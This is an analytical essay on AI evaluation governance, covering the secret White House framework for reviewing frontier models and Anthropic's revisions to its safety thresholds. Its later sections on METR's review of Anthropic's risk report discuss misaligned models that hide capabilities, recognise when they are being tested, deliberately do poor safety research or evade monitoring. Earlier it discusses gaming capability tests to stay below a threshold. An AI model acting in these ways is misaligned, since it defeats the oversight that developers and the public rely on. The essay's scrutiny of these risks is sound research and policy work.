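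The government does not appear to have published test results justifying the withdrawal. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. How much those concerns mattered is unclear. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

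### Restrictions on CAISI

The administration was also limiting what CAISI could tell the public. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It deleted the announcement a few days later. A CNN report on KQ2's website attributes the deletion to the White House, which thought the announcement would conflict with the coming order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 9 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order.

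Officials disagreed about who should do the testing. According to CNN's reporting on KEYT, some wanted to give it to the NSA, while others argued that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. CAISI has about 30 people and less than $15 million a year. It has kept testing frontier models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on government action. By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, says the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

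The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. But in 2026 the government began using its power over releases while keeping the rules for doing so secret.

### What is known about the framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers expected to read. The official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified.

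The next day officials went over the framework with selected companies. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details. CBS News reported on September 10, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not released it.

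Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Axios, and Protect Democracy summarizes their account. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently it does not clearly define "advanced capabilities" or the threat. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct a 30-day review, during which the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs every use.

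Open models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is a large gap in a system meant to find dangerous cyber abilities, because even a perfectly accurate test would not help with models that developers don't have to submit, and a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

Almost nothing is publicly known about the tests, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate they are. The order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities, but its tasks, their number and the score that makes a model "covered" are not public. It is also not known how many models have crossed the threshold, or whether a score has ever changed a release decision. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, adds that outsiders do not know which models the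 framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What the released records contain

Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on September 1. It requested the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, as well as the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a program through which the government and AI companies find and repair software vulnerabilities.

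The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It confirmed that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, and showed little else. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

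The refusal, in a letter dated October 30, was more informative than the blacked-out pages because it came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records totaling 60 pages:

- The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A draft executive order from May 24, also seven pages, is the only record that the government identified as covering its legal authority.
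- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a model.

The dates show that officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The government withheld the partners' names because it had drawn them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so the developers apparently proposed candidates from among their own customers.

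The letter withholds the framework partly under the exemption for national security information and warns of "grave damage" if it became public. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the document was unclassified. Protect Democracy had also argued in court that the government had already acknowledged the framework and disclosed it to private companies. Officials may have classified the framework after that remark, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

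### Porter's predictions and the record

The officials running this process are well shielded from challenge, as Porter's account would require. The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory license, since the order cites no statute that would authorize one. But a company relying on this argument would have to challenge a government that had recently taken two products off the market at 90 minutes' notice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

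Shielded officials still use numbers, however. The order requires three departments to develop a benchmark and a threshold together, although the NSA director has the final say and only has to consult other officials. A common score could still help the departments settle disagreements, which was also the purpose of the Green Book, and it gives officials something to show a developer who disputes a designation. Porter's account is mainly about numbers used to answer outside critics, so it does not rule out this internal use. But a simpler reason for the benchmark may be that someone has to measure cyber ability before deciding which models to review.

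Porter's idea of a "technology of distance" may explain the lack of public numbers better than the officials' strength does. A few companies and agencies take part, their staff meet in person, and the leading developers helped to shape the rules. Such a small group can rely on private understandings, which British actuaries also preferred to published standards. Companies outside the group are worse off. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules.

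Security is a competing explanation that would account for much the same secrecy about test questions and thresholds. It is a less convincing reason to withhold the legal authority or the criteria for choosing partners, which contain no test questions. The government has also withheld its legal reasoning, citing privileged advice. That claim is common in such cases, so it is only modest evidence that officials were trying to avoid scrutiny.

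Demand for disclosure has grown. In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers a month later, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling", and doubts that it will build public confidence, particularly after OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

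But few of these critics are asking mainly for scores. Protect Democracy wants to know the rules, the participants and the legal basis. The request closest to a demand for numbers came on June 30 from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. He wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He praised both CAISI and the NSA, so distrust does not explain his request.

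The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) comes closer to Porter's language when it argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Its main objection to the order is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Yet it proposes adding a second group of experts, at federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and leaving the final decision to government agencies. In Porter's terms, this would add disciplinary objectivity but not mechanical objectivity.

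The prediction that officials will publish more as outsiders gain leverage remains largely untested, because the critics have gained attention but little power. No law requires the White House to publish the framework, and nobody has yet forced it to. Officials came closest to a concession on December 3, when the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that one goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could reassure outsiders, but only if outsiders trust them or can read their findings. A court order or a new law would test the prediction better. If officials then replaced private understandings with detailed public rules, Porter's explanation would gain considerable support.

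### The case for secrecy

Publishing a test makes it easier to train a model on the answers, as has happened with coding benchmarks. Under this framework, a developer might want a lower score, because covered models face delay and inspection. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them without reducing its ability to attack other systems, and one who knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it.

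Cyber tests can themselves also be dangerous. A realistic task may contain an unpatched vulnerability or show attackers how to combine several minor ones. A criminal could use detailed results to find out which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system. Even a list of trusted partners might help a foreign intelligence service find a bank or utility that has an unreleased model and weaker security than the model's developer. Budd accepted that foreign theft of AI technology was a real risk, although he wanted more published research.

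These are good reasons to hide test questions, and fairly good ones to hide the threshold. They apply less well to the companies under review. Domestic developers have the strongest incentive to game the tests, but the order allows officials to share assessments with them "as appropriate". Keeping those shared assessments from the public doesn't stop domestic developers from gaming the tests, although it may still stop foreign ones.

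### The case for rules that people can contest

People can contest a rule they can read. The railroads contested the Army Corps's assumptions, and AI companies can contest the European Commission's rules for counting computation. The Next Web describes the American framework as a gate that companies "cannot publicly evaluate or challenge". If officials delay one company's model and approve a rival's, outsiders can't tell whether the models differed or the officials favored the rival.

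Protect Democracy argues that, as a result, California legislators have had to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and investors have had to commit money under rules they can't read. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for the group that the administration has punished AI companies before and does not deserve "blind trust". The group is a party to the lawsuit and opposes the administration on many other matters, but its argument would apply under any president, because any official with unpublished criteria would be hard to hold to account.

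Publication has disadvantages too. Companies would lobby over every clause, and officials might keep a bad threshold because changing it in public would look like a favor to someone. Publication also would not make the test valid. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation was public, and politicians still used it to support conclusions it could not establish, but Hartford and others could at least read it and object.

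### What the government could publish

The choice is not between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Some parts of an evaluation regime reveal much less about the test than others:

| Part | What outsiders could do with it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Challenge it in court or in Congress | Very low |
| Deadlines, responsible officials and appeals | Check whether companies get equal treatment | Very low |
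| Types of model covered | Plan ahead, or dispute the exemption for open models | Low |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Look for favoritism | Low for the criteria, higher for the names |
| Number of tasks and attempts, and margin of error | Find statistical faults | Fairly low |
| Value of the threshold | Judge whether it is strict enough | Moderate, since developers could aim below it |
| Tasks and detailed results | Check what the test measures | High |

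Outsiders can use a test's length to judge its precision without reading any of the tasks. Suppose the NSA covered any model that solved at least 60 percent of its tasks, with one attempt at each. A model that solves 55 percent in the long run should not be covered, but it would reach the threshold nearly three times in ten on a test of 50 tasks and less than 2 percent of the time on a test of 500. An outsider could therefore see that the short test was too crude. Even if the threshold stayed secret, the outsider could still work out the margin of error, about 14 percentage points either way for 50 tasks and about 4 for 500.

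The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, which NIST could do without naming any partner. NIST's new testing program already separates rules from content. Kelley (2026) writes in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the program grades models on "exclusive data".

People with security clearances would still have to judge whether the hidden tasks measure the right thing. The research centers that the Federation of American Scientists recommends have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. The government could reduce that problem by letting Congress choose some of the assessors and by publishing their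 overall verdict, including any dissent.

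## Developers' safety thresholds and their revision

The White House keeps its threshold for frontier models secret, but AI companies publish their own in safety frameworks. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security for a model if tests show that it could help a science graduate make a biological weapon. The developer chooses the capability, the tests and the response, usually runs the tests itself, and can change any of this later.

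Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic has since replaced most of the numbers in its framework with written arguments. This shift from rules to judgment is the opposite of the one the Army Corps made.

### The policy of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would need the stricter safeguards of level 3 if it met either of two conditions:

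- It substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks.
- It succeeded at 50 percent of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

The condition on misuse is a thick rule in Daston's sense, because experts have to decide what counts as substantial, whereas the 50 percent condition is a thin rule.

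Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation that training would have taken without any improvements in method. The company also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that its tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger a warning, but it would be tested again by 396, about two-thirds of the way to 600, so training could continue safely during that test. This works only if the testers know what score to expect from a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. A year later, Anthropic conceded that the science was too immature to predict this.

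If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyze the risk. If its staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, they could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. So even the most mechanical version of the policy left the last step to judgment, although the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

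Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

### What Anthropic dropped and why

The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes up to 2025, and the rest of the document explains the changes of February 2026:

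| Date | Number or rule dropped | What replaced it | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Level 3 safeguards at 50 percent success on self-replication tasks | A "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation | Abilities at that level would not require level 3 |
| October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
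| October 2024 | Tests every three months | Assessment after six months of improvements, or fourfold growth in effective compute | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
| October 2024 | Sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how abilities will grow | Nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be |
| March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests by the time a model reached the current level | A review of all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups |
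| February 2026 | Lists of required safeguards for future levels | A "strong argument" that risk is low | Lists were too rigid |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause whatever competitors did | Promises to delay in certain competitive situations | If one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace |

The 2024 revision also reversed the burden of proof. The original policy kept a model at level 2 unless a test showed that it had crossed the threshold, but the revision required Anthropic to make a case that the model was safely below it. This change mattered in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4.

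Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for level 3. The safeguards included stricter security against theft of the model, and programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They took extra computation and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

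A fixed pass mark might have led to a less cautious result and a lighter burden on Anthropic, since a model just below it would have needed no new safeguards. The flexibility of relying on judgment also let the company relax a requirement. In the same month, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users who got around the safeguards.

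### Risk reports in place of levels

When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

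Anthropic attributed the revision partly to ambiguous tests, but also to an "anti-regulatory political climate" and to safeguards at higher levels that no company could achieve alone. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force nine months earlier opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. In version 3.0 the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promised to delay development if it was clearly ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model and could not yet make a strong argument for safety. It made a similar promise for the case where all its competitors had strong safeguards and it did not. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing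 in other situations.

The main new instrument is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company uses it to present the evidence about its models' abilities and behavior, describe its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticize it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve it if the argument depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway.

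Anthropic (2025) had already tested the format in a pilot report, which METR reviewed, on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself.

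Some numerical thresholds remain. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a threshold for models that could automate AI research, which Anthropic defined as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, Anthropic had rewritten this definition more than once. Under version 3.4 (2026), the threshold is met if either the models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

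Anthropic's threshold requires AI to double the speed of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. It also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If more computation and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than it was before. Anthropic's reason for the second requirement is that progress in this situation would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Experts have to estimate a number because there is no test that a model passes or fails,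 so the rule depends on more judgment than it appears to.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have revised their frameworks in similar ways. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, compares successive versions. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research originally referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 the company removed the figure and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Five months later Anthropic adopted a similar doubling threshold and soon found it hard to apply. Anthropic's difficulty makes it more plausible that DeepMind had a good reason to drop the figure, but DeepMind's new wording is still no more precise than the old.

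In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The second version, from April 2025, only makes outside evaluation discretionary, and OpenAI did not include this difference among the 12 changes it listed. OpenAI did announce that it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them. DeepMind also began to consider comparisons with competitors in its decisions. Both companies allowed competition to influence their decisions before Anthropic did.

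### How much of a revision readers can see

Zhu wanted to know how many such changes a reader would notice from a company's own account of a revision. The study covers the 12 developers that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It collects 43 framework files, nine companion documents, and each developer's changelogs and announcements. Nine of the framework files are replacements that a company posted without changing the version number. In one, Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only matched the most advanced ones.

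Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

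- **Announced.** Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change.
- **Partly announced.** Anthropic stated in 2026 that it would publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the fourfold growth in effective compute as a trigger for assessment.
- **Silent.** Anthropic dropped a promise to maintain a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention it.

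The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. Under the strict standard a partly announced change counts as silent, and under the lenient standard it does not. Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account, and together they contained 392 material changes:

strict rate = (118 silent + 134 partly announced) / 392 = 64 percent

lenient rate = 118 silent / 392 = 30 percent

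The other four revisions were xAI's, which came with no account of their changes. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent. Zhu also left out the revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy that marks every edit, because a reader can find every change in it. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, version 3.0, in which 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard.

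Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This does not establish that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If one counts these too, fewer than half of all material changes were weakenings. The coding rules also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75 percent share falls to 70 percent.

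Companies were also less open about weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits sociological accounts of organizations that show outsiders a formal structure and say less about departures from it, but does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Companies seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely.

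The main limitation is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude did the first round, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Repeated runs of the same model agreed well with one another but much less with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change. Zhu then re-examined the 249 disputed rows, which lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. This is below the 0.667 that methodologists require for even tentative conclusions.

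The strict rate is therefore fairly reliable, while the lenient one depends heavily on how the coder reads vague announcements. Counting sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49 percent. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high. The use of an Anthropic model to judge Anthropic and its competitors also raises a slight concern about bias, although the strict rates for the company's two traced revisions, 56 and 67 percent, were close to the average.

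California's SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy either requirement with a general description, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. This would take little effort, since developers presumably know what they have changed.

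### Borrowed credibility or honest correction

One reading of this history is that the thresholds lent credibility to companies that had never given up the power to change them. A critic made much the same charge in a May 2025 forum post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Outsiders may trust a company more when a figure such as 50 percent makes it look as if the company has bound itself. Anthropic gained influence from its policy. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and the principles behind them helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU. A company that wanted only the credibility would probably be reluctant to admit that its numbers are poor, and would probably loosen its promises once they became hard to keep.

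The other reading is that the early numbers were poor measures, and replacing them with arguments was an honest correction. Anthropic admitted that its tests could no longer settle the most important question about biological weapons, although it could have kept reporting scores that few outsiders could challenge. It also applied costly safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. Both decisions run against the substitution claim, under which one would expect a company to keep using a faulty number and avoid relying visibly on its own judgment.

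The evidence supports treating the changes to the tests as honest corrections, but not the change to the promised response. An ambiguous test gives a company reason to look for a better test or to act more cautiously, as Anthropic did in 2025, but not to stop promising a pause. Anthropic's main reason for dropping that promise was competition, which it had foreseen in 2023 when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. It may have been right to do so, since a careful company that stops alone may achieve little. But outsiders who had trusted the original promise learned that it held only as long as the company found it reasonable.

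The October 2024 decision on self-replication is harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that success at 50 percent of the tasks would not call for level 3 safeguards after all. Its changelog gave no scores to show how close its models were to 50 percent at the time. This matters because a company that moves a threshold its models are about to cross deserves more suspicion than one that moves it well in advance.

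GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Porter's cases suggest another reason for the shift. The Corps kept its detailed rules because railroads and rival agencies continued to attack its figures. No outsider had comparable power over an AI company's safety tests, so Anthropic could return to judgment with little risk of being overruled.

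### Putting a number on an argument

Once a company relies on a "strong argument", somebody has to decide how strong it is. Engineers in other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines whether confidence in such a case can be expressed as a probability. Its example is part of an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold.

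If the components are independent and each holds with probability p, the probability that all seven hold is p^7. For 95 percent confidence in the whole,

p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

so each component needs 99.3 percent. Adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7 percent make about 5 percent, and this method does not require independence. If an expert is 95 percent sure of each component, confidence in the whole is only 70 percent. A complete safety case has many more components. With 50 of them, each would need about 99.9 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such levels when the components include judgments about the future. A different structure might help. If two independent arguments support the same claim and each has a 10 percent chance of failing, both fail only 1 percent of the time.

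Someone still has to estimate the probabilities for the components. One established technique is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's reasons and revise their figures. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of the experts. They argue that human estimates are subjective and hard for outsiders to reproduce, whereas anyone could rerun the same panel of models and read its reasoning. Such a panel is also cheap enough to run for every component and to rerun whenever the evidence changes.

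Running the panel again tests only its reliability. Models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different experience. A developer could also try several models and sets of instructions and publish the most favorable result. Zhu's repeated runs on a much easier task show the difference between consistency and correctness, since the model's answers matched each other more closely than they matched those of the person who had written the rules.

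Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster, but a forecaster has a record of past results, which predictions about AI catastrophes lack. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes scoring the research record instead, for example on whether anyone has independently verified a claim. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79. Such a score can show whether outsiders can check a safety claim, but not whether the claim is true.

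AI panels also have a problem that panels of human experts do not, because a model might be assessing itself or a closely related model. In its current policy, Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish but thought the attempt could still improve a safety case, because it forces developers to state each component and look for reasons to doubt it. A panel of models could help find those reasons, and people could check each one without having to trust the final percentage.

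## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now defends its decisions with written arguments instead of fixed thresholds, so someone outside the company has to judge whether the arguments are good. In October 2026, three METR researchers did this for one part of Anthropic's second risk report. They signed and explained their judgment but gave no score. Like the British actuaries who testified to Parliament, they were asking outsiders to rely on experienced people, although they also criticized Anthropic.

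### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

METR reviewed the section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a misaligned model might deliberately do poor safety research while appearing to cooperate. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The rating covered the models Anthropic had by mid-July, and the company said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

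Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. Four concern the models: they probably hide no strong abilities from the company, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, misalignment that appears only in certain situations should also do little harm, and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Two concern safeguards, such as programs that check records of the models' work and barriers that limit what a model can reach. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that nobody is likely to have deliberately built misalignment into a model. The report also includes a review of this assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

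The claim about pervasive misalignment is the hardest to establish. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it designed the training to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. It describes such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone and "very unlikely" overall.

That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned in this way, and each kind of evidence cuts the odds to a third. The odds fall to

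(1/3)^4 = 1/81

which is a probability of about 1.2 percent. But if a misaligned model would have looked equally good on two of the four, because it could tell when someone was testing it, those two add nothing. The odds are then 1/9 and the probability is 10 percent. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, conceding that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

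### What METR concluded

The October review was fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. For a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

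METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone can consistently agree with a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. The risk of a catastrophe is roughly the product of three probabilities:

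P(misaligned) × P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(safeguards fail)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The invented figures below compare a reader who accepts Anthropic's evidence about alignment and safeguards with one who doubts it.

| | Reader who accepts the evidence | Reader who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 2% | 30% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 30% | 60% |
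| Risk if the chance that it is able is 1% | 0.006% | 0.18% |
| Risk if the chance that it is able is 50% | 0.3% | 9% |

Both readers can call the risk low when the model is weak, but with a strong model the doubter faces a risk that hardly anyone would accept. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore little evidence about the risk from their successors.

The evidence about capabilities is also getting weaker. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged that the model was a roughly normal advance on its predecessors and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A small amount of information from Anthropic supported this judgment. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had found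 that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If that continues, METR will have to rely more on the parts of Anthropic's argument that it found inadequate.

METR had reasons to avoid a single score. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check one against, and METR's own studies of software patches had shown how far a test score can exceed the share of patches experts would accept. A percentage would also have looked more precise than the reasoning behind it. If numbers substitute for trust, a small organization with no official standing should rely on them for protection, so the review is modest evidence against that claim. But METR does not decide whether Anthropic may release a model. It may not need a rule because no company can accuse it of applying one unfairly.

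### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic's internal report contained examples, left out of the public version, that led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who reads only the public report will therefore get too favorable an impression of the monitoring, and can correct it only by taking METR's word. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the examples were or whether another expert would have interpreted them the same way.

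As with the government's cyber tests, publishing the details could help attackers, and a later model might learn from them how to evade the monitoring. METR's review is more credible because the hidden evidence reflected badly on Anthropic, which could have blocked the review. A favorable verdict based on secret evidence would deserve more suspicion. Still, readers cannot tell from published reviews how often a company has blocked one.

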